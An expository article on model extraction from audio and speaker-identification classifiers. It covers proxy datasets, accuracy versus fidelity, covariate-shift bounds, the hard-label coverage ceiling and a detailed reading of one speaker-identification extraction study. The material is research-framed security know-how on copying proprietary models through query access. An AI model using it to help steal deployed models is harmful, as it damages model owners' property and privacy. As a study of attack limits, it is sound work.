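# Model extraction from audio and speech classifiers with a mismatched proxy dataset

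## How a classifier is copied from its answers, and how the copy is scored

Model extraction, also called model stealing, means copying a machine-learning model when one can only send it inputs and read its answers. The usual target is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Its owner sells access to it over the internet and keeps its workings and training data private. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied models from the commercial services of BigML and Amazon. Image classifiers have since become the most studied target. Researchers call the deployed classifier the victim model, and the copy has several names, including the surrogate.

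The copier rarely has the victim's training data, so it uses a proxy dataset of roughly similar inputs. *Generative Extraction of Audio Classifiers for Speaker Identification* (Afonja, Bourtoule and colleagues, 2022) is the main study of how this mismatch affects accuracy in audio. The victim recognised speakers from audiobook recordings, the copier had interview clips, and the surrogate ended 20 to 30 percentage points less accurate than the victim. This gap is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs the copier sent to the victim and which test produced the score.

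### Three steps

The copier first collects inputs, which need no labels, then sends them to the victim and records its answers. An input together with its answer is a query. Finally, the copier trains a surrogate on these pairs as it would any classifier, but with the victim's answers in place of human labels.

In the study by Afonja and colleagues, the victim was a small neural network trained on LibriSpeech, a corpus of public-domain audiobooks. The queries came from VoxCeleb, a collection of speech clips from interview videos on YouTube. The copier knew the victim's exact architecture and training settings, including the learning rate. This knowledge favored the copier, but it rules out a badly chosen network as the reason the surrogate lost accuracy.

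Victims differ in how much they reveal. Suppose a clip gets a probability of 0.55 for Ana, 0.40 for Ben and 0.05 for Cleo. A victim that returns hard labels gives only "Ana"; one that returns soft labels gives all three numbers. Training on soft labels usually means minimising the cross-entropy

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x_i)\,\log g_k(x_i),$$

where $f_k(x_i)$ is the probability that the victim assigns to class $k$ for input $x_i$, $g_k(x_i)$ is the surrogate's, $n$ is the number of queries and $K$ the number of classes. With a hard label one of the $f_k$ equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so the inner sum shrinks to a single term and the near-tie between Ana and Ben disappears. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers, and every one that compared the two kinds of answer got better surrogates from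 probabilities.

Distillation is a standard technique for training one model to match another's outputs, and most of it happens with the owner's consent. For example, a company that wants a smaller, cheaper version of its large model can train a small model to imitate it. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) note in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* that work on distillation commonly assumes the original training data are available and the large model's internals can be inspected. Extraction can use only the distillation methods that learn from a finished model's outputs. The copier also has to find other data to train on, instead of using the data the model was built for as the owner does.

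### Why anyone relies on a proxy dataset

Copiers use a mismatched proxy dataset because the victim's training data are private and because of cost. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) describe the common assumption that in-distribution data (data from the same source as the victim's training set) are scarce and expensive, so copiers try to save money with out-of-distribution queries.

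They doubt that extraction really saves money. Labelling the 60,000 small photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, costs about $2,400 at commercial rates. A copier with 3,000 in-distribution images could therefore pay up to $0.80 per answer before extraction cost more than labelling the whole collection. A copier with no real data, using a method that takes 20 million synthetic queries, saves money only below $0.00012 per answer. These figures leave out the cost of collecting the photographs, which is fair for pictures of cats and trucks. It is less fair for recordings of particular people, which a stranger may be unable to get at any price, so the case for a proxy dataset is probably stronger in speaker identification than in this example.

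A proxy dataset may resemble the victim's training data closely or hardly at all. Oliynyk and colleagues sort the copier's data into four categories, three of which are described here. Original data come from the same distribution as the victim's training set, even if the victim never saw those particular examples. Problem-domain data share the context but not the distribution, such as interview speech sent to a victim trained on audiobook speech. Non-problem-domain data share neither, such as street noise sent to a speaker classifier. Some attacks on image classifiers come close to this third case. In the Knockoff Nets attack, which Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) re-examined in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, the copier does not know what the victim's classes mean and queries the victim with general photographs from ImageNet.

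The last category is artificial data, meaning synthetic inputs. Oliynyk and colleagues call an attack data-free whenever the surrogate trains on no real examples, even if the generator of the synthetic ones learned from real data. The method that Afonja and colleagues finally recommend is data-free by this definition, since its queries come from a speech generator. But that generator was trained on VoxCeleb, so under a stricter definition that allows no real data at any stage, the method is a proxy-dataset attack with an extra step. The stricter definition is more useful for judging the effect of a mismatch.

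Problem-domain data are the least studied category. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber found them in 18% of the papers they reviewed, against 49% for non-problem-domain data, although they consider problem-domain attacks potentially the most threatening because such images are easy to gather. The image literature therefore has the fewest studies of the kind needed for comparison with the speaker study.

### What an audio classifier takes in

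An audio classifier receives a short recording and returns a class. In speaker identification, the classes are people on a fixed list (1,251 for the LibriSpeech victim). In keyword spotting, they are a few spoken commands, such as "stop" or "left". In environmental sound classification, they are sources of sound, such as a siren, rain or a barking dog.

An ordinary classifier with a fixed list of speakers has no class for "somebody else", so it gives a stranger's voice the name of whichever listed speaker scores highest. If the proxy dataset contains only strangers, every answer names the wrong person, and the surrogate has to learn from those answers anyway.

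Studies also differ in how they represent the sound given to the classifier. A raw waveform is the microphone signal as a list of amplitudes. At the common sampling rate of 16 kHz, one second of sound is 16,000 numbers. The networks in the speaker study took in about one second at a time.

The alternative is a spectrogram, which records how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. To make a log-Mel spectrogram, software cuts the recording into short overlapping slices, measures the energy at each frequency in each slice, and pools the frequencies into a few dozen bands. The bands are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones because they follow the mel scale, which approximates how far apart two pitches sound to a listener. The software then takes the logarithm of each band's energy. With 64 bands and 100 slices a second, both typical choices, one second of audio becomes a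 grid of 6,400 numbers that a network can process much like a grey-scale picture.

A spectrogram differs from a photograph, though, in how it responds to shifts. Moving a shape sideways or up in a photograph leaves it the same shape, but in a spectrogram a sideways shift changes only when a sound occurs, while an upward shift changes its pitch. This kind of spectrogram also discards phase, the relative timing of the component waves. Afonja and colleagues point out that phase affects the timbre of a voice and that losing it may hurt speaker identification. They used waveforms because spectrograms would have made it hard to separate effects specific to sound from effects of treating sound as an image. The choice is sensible, but their numbers may not hold for a victim that takes log-Mel input.

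Extraction research has mostly neglected audio and speech classifiers. Oliynyk and colleagues gathered 97 papers on stealing a model's behaviour, 47 of them about image classifiers. The other fields they name include text, graphs, recommender systems and autonomous driving, but not audio. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) has a section on attacks tailored to particular kinds of data, with parts on text, vision and graph models but none on audio.

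### Accuracy and fidelity

Two scores do most of the work. Write $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ for the top class that the victim and the surrogate give to input $x$, and $y$ for the true class. Over $N$ test inputs,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[g(x_i)=y_i], \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[g(x_i)=f(x_i)],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the equality holds and 0 if not. Accuracy compares the surrogate with the truth. Fidelity compares it with the victim, mistakes included. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, tie the two to different motives: someone who wants a free working product cares about accuracy, while someone who wants to study the victim's weak points before attacking it needs the errors copied too.

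Take ten test clips, a victim that gets eight right, and two different surrogates.

| | Victim | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips 1–6 | right | right | right |
| Clips 7–8 | right | wrong | wrong |
| Clips 9–10 | wrong | wrong, same names as the victim | right |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Fidelity | – | 80% | 60% |

Surrogate A is less accurate than surrogate B, but it is the better copy because it agrees with the victim on more clips. Surrogate B is exactly as accurate as the victim but disagrees with it on four clips out of ten.

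The two scores constrain each other. If the victim's accuracy is $a$ and the surrogate's is $b$, both are right, and so agree, on at least $a+b-1$ of the clips. Exactly one is right, so they disagree, on at least $|a-b|$ of the clips. Fidelity therefore lies between $a+b-1$ (or zero, if that is negative) and $1-|a-b|$. Surrogate A's fidelity is at the top of its range, and surrogate B's is at the bottom of its range.

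Retained accuracy is the surrogate's accuracy divided by the victim's, which is 75% for A and 100% for B. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) notes that published figures can be absolute or relative to the victim. The two can give different impressions. A surrogate that scores 72% against a victim's 90% and one that scores 48% against a victim's 60% both retain 80%, but the first loses 18 percentage points and the second loses 12.

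### Volume and coverage

The remaining measures describe the queries. Volume is the number of answered queries used to train the surrogate, which can be far smaller than the number sent. In one experiment, Afonja and colleagues generated 3 million synthetic clips for the victim to label and kept 222,593 of them for training. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend comparing the number of queries with the size of the victim's training set. Most attacks with real images use between 0.01 and 1 query per training example, while data-free attacks that send millions of queries use at least 100 per example.

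Coverage is the share of the victim's classes that are its top answer for at least one clip in the proxy dataset. If the victim has 1,251 speakers as classes and 900 of them appear as top answers, coverage is 72%. The measure is crude because a speaker who appears once counts as much as one who appears a thousand times.

### Which test set

A surrogate's accuracy at speaker identification can't be measured on interview clips like those it was trained on, because the people in them are not on the victim's list and no answer could be correct. Fidelity can be computed on these clips, but it overstates how well the surrogate copies the victim. In the example with 72% coverage, 351 speakers never appeared in the surrogate's training labels. The victim would rarely name them when labelling similar test clips either, so the surrogate would lose almost no fidelity for being unable to recognise them.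 The victim's own test set includes all 1,251 speakers, so the surrogate's score there reflects the speakers it can't recognise.

Agreement between a surrogate and its victim can depend heavily on the choice of inputs. Jagielski and colleagues trained surrogates of a clothing-picture classifier on the victim's own training images, changing only the random elements of training. Agreement was 93.4% on ordinary test images and 60.2% on images made of random pixels. Even with perfectly matched data, about one ordinary test image in fifteen was classified differently, so a study of mismatch should not attribute that part of the disagreement to the proxy dataset. It can isolate the effect of mismatch by comparing its surrogate with a second one trained on the original data.

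A real copier usually has no access to the victim's test set and has to judge the copy on whatever data are available. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber report that copiers tend to overestimate their success when their data are simpler than the victim's and underestimate it when their data are more complex. Their experiments used image classifiers, but we can expect the same in audio because a copy tends to score higher on easier test data.

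Many different models can have high fidelity to the victim, even on the right test set. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) copied classifiers of US census records, then made thousands of slight variants of each surrogate by randomly switching off a few of its units. When the task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, fidelity to the victim stayed mostly above 85%, but even the mildest variants included one that disagreed with the reference model on 8 to 10% of people. They also report that between 20% and 74% of people received a conflicting prediction from some variant, but the 8 to 10% figure is more informative because the other measure includes anyone for whom even one of 5,000 variants gives a different prediction.

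Oliynyk and colleagues ask researchers to report accuracy and fidelity together with the victim's accuracy, to leave a predefined test set intact, and to check the copier's data for overlap with the victim's. No metric they looked for appeared in all 47 image papers. The speaker study reports the victim's accuracy, the volume and the coverage, but it scores its surrogates only by accuracy. The better of its surrogates trained directly on VoxCeleb reached 73.45% accuracy against the victim's 94.33%, so by the bounds above its fidelity is between 68% and 79%.

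## What theory predicts when the queries come from the wrong distribution

A copier discards any labels that come with the proxy dataset, such as the speakers' names in VoxCeleb, and uses the victim's labels instead. The victim would give a recording the same label whether it came from the proxy dataset or from the owner's private collection, so the two datasets differ only in which recordings they contain.

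Statisticians call this covariate shift. *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation* (Popp, Laube et al., 2025) defines it as a change in the distribution of inputs between training and test while the probability of each output, given the input, stays the same. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (Zhu, Hu et al., 2024) applies the term to extraction directly. A surrogate trained without in-distribution samples learns from the target model's own outputs, but for inputs drawn from a different distribution than the target's.

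If success means agreeing with the victim, copying a model is easier than many transfer problems because the correct labelling rule stays the same between training and use. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter trained on one group's email and then used by someone new. If the new user has a different idea of what counts as spam, even unlimited email from the first group will teach the filter a partly wrong rule.

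Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, define success as the lowest possible probability that the copy disagrees with the victim on the victim's private data. However, the copier can only reduce disagreement on the inputs available. The standard remedy for covariate shift is to give more weight to training examples that are common in the target data, but this is little use to a copier who doesn't know what the private data look like. Weighting also can't make up for kinds of input that the proxy dataset does not contain.

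### A bound on the disagreement

The disagreement $e_P(s,v)$ is the probability that surrogate $s$ and victim $v$ give different top classes to an input drawn from distribution $P$. The copier can measure $e_{\text{proxy}}(s,v)$, but the quantity of interest is $e_{\text{private}}(s,v)$, which is one minus the fidelity on the victim's own kind of data.

Ben-David and colleagues connect the two through a hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$, meaning a set of classifiers, such as all the functions that one network architecture can compute as its weights vary. In the speaker study the copier used the victim's architecture, so the victim and the surrogate belong to the same class. The distance between the two distributions, called the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence, is

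$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} = 2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\bigl|e_{\text{proxy}}(h,h')-e_{\text{private}}(h,h')\bigr|.$$

To find it, one would search all pairs of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ for the pair whose rate of disagreement changes most between the two distributions, and double that change. Half the divergence therefore lies between 0 and 1. The bound takes two lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
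e_{\text{private}}(s,v) &= e_{\text{proxy}}(s,v)+\bigl[e_{\text{private}}(s,v)-e_{\text{proxy}}(s,v)\bigr]\\
&\le e_{\text{proxy}}(s,v)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line adds and subtracts the same number. The second holds because the search includes the pair of surrogate and victim, so the change in their disagreement can't exceed the largest change found.

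Ben-David and colleagues consider only two classes, but the derivation above holds for any number of classes if two models disagree whenever their top classes differ. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) define disagreement this way in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*.

The usual form of the theorem has one more term, $\lambda$, the lowest combined error that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves on the two distributions. It covers cases where no classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ fits both, for example because the two groups of email users disagree about spam. In extraction, $\lambda=0$ because the victim belongs to $\mathcal{H}$ and, as the labelling rule, has zero error on both distributions. If the copier chooses a smaller network that can't reproduce the victim, one has to enlarge $\mathcal{H}$ to include both, which can only increase the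 divergence.

The bound also limits the loss of accuracy, because accuracy can't fall by more than the rate of disagreement. Suppose a surrogate disagrees with the speaker victim on 5% of proxy clips and half the divergence is 0.20. It then disagrees on at most 25% of private clips. The victim's accuracy was 94.33%, so the surrogate's is at least 69.33%.

### Why the bound doesn't predict accuracy

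The 0.20 in that example is invented, and a realistic figure would probably be much closer to 1. Rosenfeld and Garg note that bounds of this kind are usually vacuous in real-world settings. For any speaker classifier, there could be a second one that gives the same answers on clips that sound like interviews and different answers on clips that sound like audiobooks. A large network can presumably tell the two kinds of recording apart, so a flexible class of classifiers contains such pairs. Half the divergence is then close to 1, and the bound allows the surrogate to disagree with the victim on up to about 100% of private clips.

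The actual victim is unlikely to behave like that second classifier. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that nobody chooses the true labelling rule to make the trained model fail. The victim wasn't designed to make the copy fail either, since its owner finished training it before the first query arrived. The actual loss can be far below the worst case. Truong and colleagues copied a classifier of house-number digits to over 84% accuracy using random inputs, which a network could easily distinguish from photographs.

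Divergence is more useful for ranking datasets than for bounding error. Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers to label reviews of one kind of product as positive or negative, then tested them on clothing reviews. They estimated the distance between two kinds of review by training a linear classifier to tell them apart. Products more distant from clothing gave higher test error. For books and DVDs, however, the distance alone was well above one half, which is useless as a limit on error because random guessing is wrong half the time. In extraction, a copier lacks the unlabelled private clips this test requires, so only the victim's owner or a researcher can run it.

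In its review of earlier theory, *Iterative Calibration and Learning* (2026) credits Ge and colleagues with a 2024 guarantee for maximum likelihood, the principle behind cross-entropy training. When a parametric model can represent the true rule, training on the source data alone has minimax guarantees, meaning roughly that no other method has a much better worst case. The difficulty depends on Fisher information, a measure of how much the inputs reveal about the model's parameters, and the theory doesn't require every kind of target input to be reasonably common in the source data. A copier who knows the victim's architecture can use a model that represents the victim's rule, but it's much less clear that a neural network trained on a limited number of queries behaves like the models in the proof. Still, a proxy dataset that looks very different from the private data can do little harm to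 the copy if its queries reveal what matters about the victim.

### Four speakers and a missing half

A toy example shows how a surrogate can match the victim's answer to every query and still fail on the test set. The victim identifies four speakers by pitch alone, with thresholds at 120, 150 and 200 Hz. It classifies every test clip correctly, and each speaker supplies a quarter of the clips. The attacker's proxy dataset contains only voices above 160 Hz.

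| Pitch | Victim's answer | Share of test clips | Answer of a surrogate trained on hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 120 Hz | Dan | 25% | Cleo |
| 120–150 Hz | Ben | 25% | Cleo |
| 150–200 Hz | Cleo | 25% | Cleo |
| Above 200 Hz | Ana | 25% | Ana |

The copier receives only the hard labels "Cleo" and "Ana". From these the surrogate can learn the cut at 200 Hz and agree with the victim on every query. Its training data has no clips labelled "Dan" or "Ben", so it gets all their clips wrong and scores at most 50%. It scores less if too few queries fall near 200 Hz to place that cut accurately, and no number of extra queries above 160 Hz would raise its score past 50%.

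We can calculate the divergence in this case. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of all classifiers with the four names in this order and three cuts anywhere on the pitch scale, so that some names may have no band. Suppose Cleo's clips are spread evenly over her band, and the queries are distributed like the private clips above 160 Hz. Then a fifth of Cleo's clips and all of Dan's and Ben's lie below 160 Hz. Together these are 55% of the private clips, but none of the queries fall in that range. Two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ can agree everywhere above 160 Hz and disagree everywhere below it, so half the divergence is 0.55. The surrogate's disagreement on the queries is zero, so the bound allows up to 55% disagreement on private clips. The true figure is 50%. The bound is nearly exact here because the surrogate is wrong about almost everything below 160 Hz.

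### The coverage ceiling

The same reasoning works for any number of classes. Let $C$ be the set of classes that appear at least once among the victim's top answers to the queries, and let $\pi_k$ be the share of test inputs that belong to class $k$. With hard labels,

$$\text{accuracy} \le \sum_{k\in C}\pi_k.$$

To classify a clip of speaker $k$ correctly, a surrogate must output $k$, but hard labels provide no evidence about what a missing speaker sounds like. Cross-entropy training also pushes the missing speaker's probability towards zero on every query. The ceiling holds strictly only if the surrogate never predicts a missing speaker. A network might do so by accident on an unfamiliar clip, but the prediction would rarely be correct.

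If all speakers are equally common in the test set, the ceiling equals the coverage, which was 72% in the earlier example. If the 351 speakers missing in that example supply only a tenth of the test clips, the ceiling is 90%. Most surrogates will fall short of the ceiling, since a speaker counts as covered after a single query and one clip is rarely enough to learn a voice. Afonja and colleagues used speech generators to increase both the coverage and the number of their queries, which makes sense if surrogates were limited by both.

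### How soft labels get past the ceiling

Soft labels contain numbers for speakers who never come first. Suppose the toy victim's probabilities for Ben and Cleo at pitch $x$ satisfy

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{Ben}}(x)}{p_{\text{Cleo}}(x)}=\frac{150-x}{5},$$

and that similar formulas hold at the other two cuts. At 165 Hz the log-ratio is −3 and at 175 Hz it is −5. A surrogate that represents the log-ratio as a straight line can fit these two values and extend the line. It reaches zero at 150 Hz, where Ben overtakes Cleo, and the surrogate has found a cut 10 Hz below the lowest query. It can find the cut between Dan and Ben in the same way and score 100%.

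Dan's probability at 165 Hz, however, is about six in a million. If the victim's owner rounds the probabilities to three decimals, Dan's becomes zero, the surrogate can recover only Ben, and its ceiling is 75%. Zhu and colleagues describe a related problem: real networks tend to be so overconfident that their soft labels are almost hard labels. The usual remedy in distillation is to raise the temperature, a number that divides the network's raw scores before they become probabilities, so that small probabilities grow and affect training more. Zhu and colleagues prove that a copier can do this without seeing the raw scores, because the logarithms of the probabilities equal those scores up to a constant. However, raising the temperature can't restore digits that the owner has rounded away.

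Real networks can exceed the hard-label ceiling. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a large network on handwritten digits, then trained a smaller one on its soft labels for every image except the 3s. The test set has 10,000 images, of which 1,010 are 3s, so the ceiling is 89.9%. The smaller network made 206 errors, for an accuracy of 97.9%, and recognised 877 of the 3s.

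Most of the network's mistakes came from a low bias for the class "3", meaning the constant it adds to that class's score. When Hinton and colleagues raised this bias, the network got 98.6% of the 3s right. In a harder test, they kept only the 7s and 8s, about a fifth of the digits. Lowering the biases for 7 and 8 cut the error rate from 47.3% to 13.2%. They chose both corrections to give the best results on the test set, which a copier usually doesn't have. But even the uncorrected accuracy of 52.7% in the harder test is far above the ceiling of roughly 20%.

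In linear models it is possible to prove when soft labels are enough. Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, consider a teacher that separates two classes with a weight vector $w_*$ of $d$ numbers, and a student of the same form that starts from zero and trains by gradient descent on $n$ soft labels. The student's weights converge to

$$\hat w=\begin{cases} w_*, & n\ge d,\\ X(X^{\mathsf T}X)^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}w_*, & n<d,\end{cases}$$

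where the columns of $X$ are the queries. With at least $d$ queries the student recovers the teacher exactly. With fewer it learns the projection of $w_*$ onto the span of the queries, which is the part of the teacher's rule that lies in directions the queries cover.

The first result does not depend on how closely the queries resemble the private data. It requires only that the query distribution have a density, which rules out queries confined to a flat slice of the input space. For a linear rule on one second of raw sound, 16,000 suitable queries would be enough.

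Audio can easily break that condition. Telephone recordings contain almost no energy above 4 kHz. If all the queries were telephone clips, a linear surrogate that started from zero would keep almost no weight on higher frequencies, no matter how many clips the copier sent. The copier then could not fully copy a victim that relied on those frequencies for studio recordings.

The student's initial weights also matter. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) extends the result to a student that starts with weights $w_0$ and finishes at $w_0+P_X(w_*-w_0)$, where $P_X$ is the projection onto the span of the data. Training closes the gap between student and teacher only in directions that the data cover, and the student keeps its initial weights in the others. A linear surrogate pretrained on other speech could therefore do better on high frequencies than one that started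 from zero.

How far this carries over to nonlinear networks is an empirical question. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained teachers to memorise random inputs with random labels. There was no general pattern to learn, so a student that did well on examples it hadn't seen must have copied the teacher. In the linear case, with 1,600-dimensional inputs, students needed roughly 1,600 soft-labelled examples to get at least 99% of the unseen ones right, which is close to Phuong and Lampert's $n \ge d$.

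Behrens and Zdeborová then tested a network with one hidden layer and 100 classes. When they removed every input of one class from the student's training set, the student still recognised that class well. When they kept those inputs but set the class's entry to zero in the soft labels of inputs from all other classes, accuracy on that class collapsed, while accuracy on the other classes stayed almost normal. So the student had learned about the class mainly from the small probabilities assigned to it on other inputs. However, the student's training and test inputs came from the same distribution, and the temperature was high, at 20, so a copier with a mismatched proxy dataset should expect to learn less.

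### Agreement on the queries, disagreement elsewhere

Many surrogates can fit the same queries, which is called underdetermination. With hard labels in the four-speaker example, a surrogate that labels every low voice "Cleo" fits perfectly, and so does one that labels voices below 130 Hz "Ana". The training method, the random starting weights and the architecture determine how the surrogate labels voices below 130 Hz. Underdetermination can occur even when coverage is complete.

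Popp and colleagues trained a student to copy a teacher that labelled photographs of faces female or male. In the student's training set, all the women were young and blond and all the men were old and not blond. The set covered both classes and the student had soft labels, but it could still match the teacher on these images by using hair colour or age. On test images with every combination of sex, age and hair colour, the two disagreed 2,351 times, and 96% of the disagreements were on combinations missing from training. In a similar experiment with birds and backgrounds, the figure was 94%.

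Six of the eight face combinations and two of the four bird combinations were missing, so if all combinations were equally common in the test set, 75% and 50% of disagreements would fall on the missing ones by chance. This makes the reported percentages a little less striking, but they are still well above these levels. In audio, the equivalent would be a surrogate that learned to recognise a microphone or a noisy room because the victim gave most clips recorded that way the same label.

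In their June 2026 study, Baltz and colleagues, whose census experiment came up earlier, looked for underdetermination in high-fidelity copies. They used 60% of each dataset to train the victim, 20% to query it and 20% for testing. For each dataset they trained one victim and copied it once with each of two attacks. They then made variants of each copy by using dropout to switch off 1% to 10% of its units, drawing 5,000 variants at each of ten rates, or 500 for text.

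For chest X-rays, fidelity stayed near 96% at every dropout rate. No variant disagreed with the reference surrogate on more than 4.35% of images, but the share of images on which at least one variant disagreed rose from about 30% to over 70%. For a model that judges the sentiment of financial news, fidelity was between 92% and 95%, and at dropout rates up to 3%, between 14% and 32% of the texts received a conflicting label from at least one variant.

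Another census task was to predict whether a person had moved house in the past year. Each variant disagreed with the reference for almost no one, yet between 40% and 100% of people received a conflicting prediction from at least one variant. Even if each of 5,000 variants changed the prediction for only one person in a thousand, there would be five changes per person on average.

Baltz and colleagues consider their estimates conservative, because dropout produces only variants close to one surrogate and the surrogates had the same architecture as their victims. But the variants were not trained separately on the queries, so some of their disagreement may come from dropout itself rather than from behaviour the queries did not determine. The queries were also in-distribution. Mismatched queries should leave more room for disagreement on private data, since fewer of them fall near those data.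 Testing this would require training several surrogates separately on the same mismatched queries and comparing them on the victim's own test set.

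## Speaker identification: the direct test of a proxy dataset

Afonja and colleagues wanted to know whether attacks developed on photographs would also work on sound, and they describe their study as the first attempt to extract an audio classifier. They copied the same victim twice, first using the victim's own training recordings as queries and then using recordings of other people from another source. The victim scored 94.33%, the first surrogate 94.31%, and the second 73.45%. Copying works almost perfectly with the original data, so the 21-point difference comes from the change of queries.

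### The victim and what the copier knew

The victim is a small network from a 2018 online post by Oscar Knagg. It has four convolutional layers, which slide learned filters along the waveform, and two fully connected layers. The first layer's filters span 32 samples, or 2 milliseconds. Afonja and colleagues chose this network because it is simple and works reasonably well, so their results are for a modest network rather than the specialised systems that lead speaker recognition.

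The victim's dataset combines the four parts of LibriSpeech labelled "clean", with one reader left out so that it has the same number of speakers as VoxCeleb, 1,251. Of its 137,779 clips, 83,170 are in the training set, 27,562 in the test set and the rest in the validation set. Every reader appears in all three sets.

Besides the architecture and learning rate, the copier knew the optimiser, the batch size and the number of epochs (passes through the training data). The proxy dataset was about as large as the victim's and served the same purpose. In some experiments with synthetic queries, the copier also knew how many training clips each speaker had. Afonja and colleagues chose these assumptions to show defenders a worst case. The paper describes training on hard labels and on soft labels but doesn't specify which produced its results. This matters because only hard labels impose the coverage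 ceiling.

### Audiobooks and interviews

LibriSpeech contains about 1,000 hours of English read aloud for the LibriVox audiobook project, according to OpenSLR's *LibriSpeech ASR corpus*. The audio comes from MP3 files, so it has already gone through lossy compression. According to *Librispeech* (Panayotov, Chen and colleagues, 2015), the "clean" readers were those whose speech an automatic speech recognizer transcribed most accurately. On average, they have better recordings and accents closer to US English. By using only the clean parts, Afonja and colleagues gave their victim model an especially uniform set of voices.

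VoxCeleb is much more varied. Nagrani, Chung and Zisserman (2017, *VoxCeleb*) collected it automatically by searching YouTube for celebrities' names plus the word "interview", then using face recognition and lip movements to find the moments when the right person was talking. The videos come from red carpets, stadiums, quiet studios and hand-held devices. They contain laughter, background chatter, echo and overlapping voices, and the speakers have many accents.

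Every VoxCeleb query therefore differs from the victim's training data in its recording conditions, and its speaker is presumably never one of the 1,251 readers. The surrogate trains only on celebrity speech labelled with audiobook readers' names, with no recordings of the readers themselves until the test.

The experiment can't separate these two differences, although LibriSpeech offers an easy way to do so. Using its "other" parts as queries would have changed the speakers while keeping the audiobook style. The remaining loss with VoxCeleb could then have been attributed mostly to recording conditions.

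Research on speaker verification gives some idea of how much recording conditions matter. A verification system decides whether two recordings come from the same person by scoring their similarity and accepting pairs above a threshold. Its equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects pairs at the same rate, and guessing gives 50%. *TidyVoice* (Farhadipour, Marquenie and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on sentences volunteers read aloud for Mozilla's Common Voice project and compared it with a network of the same architecture trained on YouTube speech.

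| Training speech | Error on read speech | Error on VoxCeleb | Error on online conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read aloud | 0.39% | 11.1–15.7% | 4.86% |
| YouTube | 3.34% | 0.39–1.11% | 2.81% |

Each network does worse on the other's material, and the drop is much larger for the one trained on read speech. Some of the 3.34% is due to language differences, because the read speech covers 81 languages and the YouTube-trained networks did poorly on a few of them. But Farhadipour and colleagues had cleaned their read-speech corpus with a YouTube-trained network, discarding clips it classified as the wrong person, which probably made the test easier for similar networks.

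Speaking style seems to be the smaller part of the problem. The network trained on read speech handles online conversations much better than the equally spontaneous interviews in VoxCeleb. *Do Speech Representations Preserve Regional Accent Across Read and Spontaneous Speech?* (2026) also supports this, reporting that with networks built for speaker recognition, the closest match to a person's read speech was that person's own spontaneous speech about 99% of the time.

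Differences in recording equipment reduce accuracy more. *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) ran 18 public speaker systems through 11 groups of tests. The average equal error rate was between 15% and 18% when the two recordings came from different devices or channels, 24.76% in the accent and dialect tests, and 27.36% across genres of media speech. Each group mixes several kinds of change, and the genre figure comes from one Chinese corpus. The systems were also ready-made, many of them trained on thousands of speakers, whereas the victim in the extraction study was a much smaller network.

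### Recognising the recording instead of the voice

The victim may have learned to recognise microphones and rooms as well as people. If a volunteer always records at home with the same equipment, the faint hum of that equipment identifies them almost as well as their voice does. To counter this kind of shortcut, Luu, Bell and Renals (2019), in *Channel adversarial training for speaker verification and diarization*, trained a speaker network to discard information about which recording a clip came from. On VoxCeleb this reduced the equal error rate by 4% relative to a standard baseline, while using less training data. This small gain could mean that the shortcut matters little there or that the training removed only part of it.

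*Probing Deep Speaker Embeddings for Speaker-related Tasks* (2022) directly tested what such networks retain. A classifier identified which of 232 recordings a clip came from, using the vector that a network computed for the clip, with up to 86.21% accuracy. Some of this accuracy may come from voices, because different recordings usually feature different people.

In the extraction study, each reader has clips in both the training and the test set, and Afonja and colleagues describe no step to keep clips from one book or session in the same set. A victim that relied on microphone cues could therefore score well on its own test set. The surrogate would have to learn those cues from YouTube clips recorded with other microphones, which might account for some of the lost accuracy. Testing on books absent from the victim's training data would show how much. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn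 more generally in their review of speaker recognition, *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, that good results on matched recordings don't establish that a system has found a stable signature of the person.

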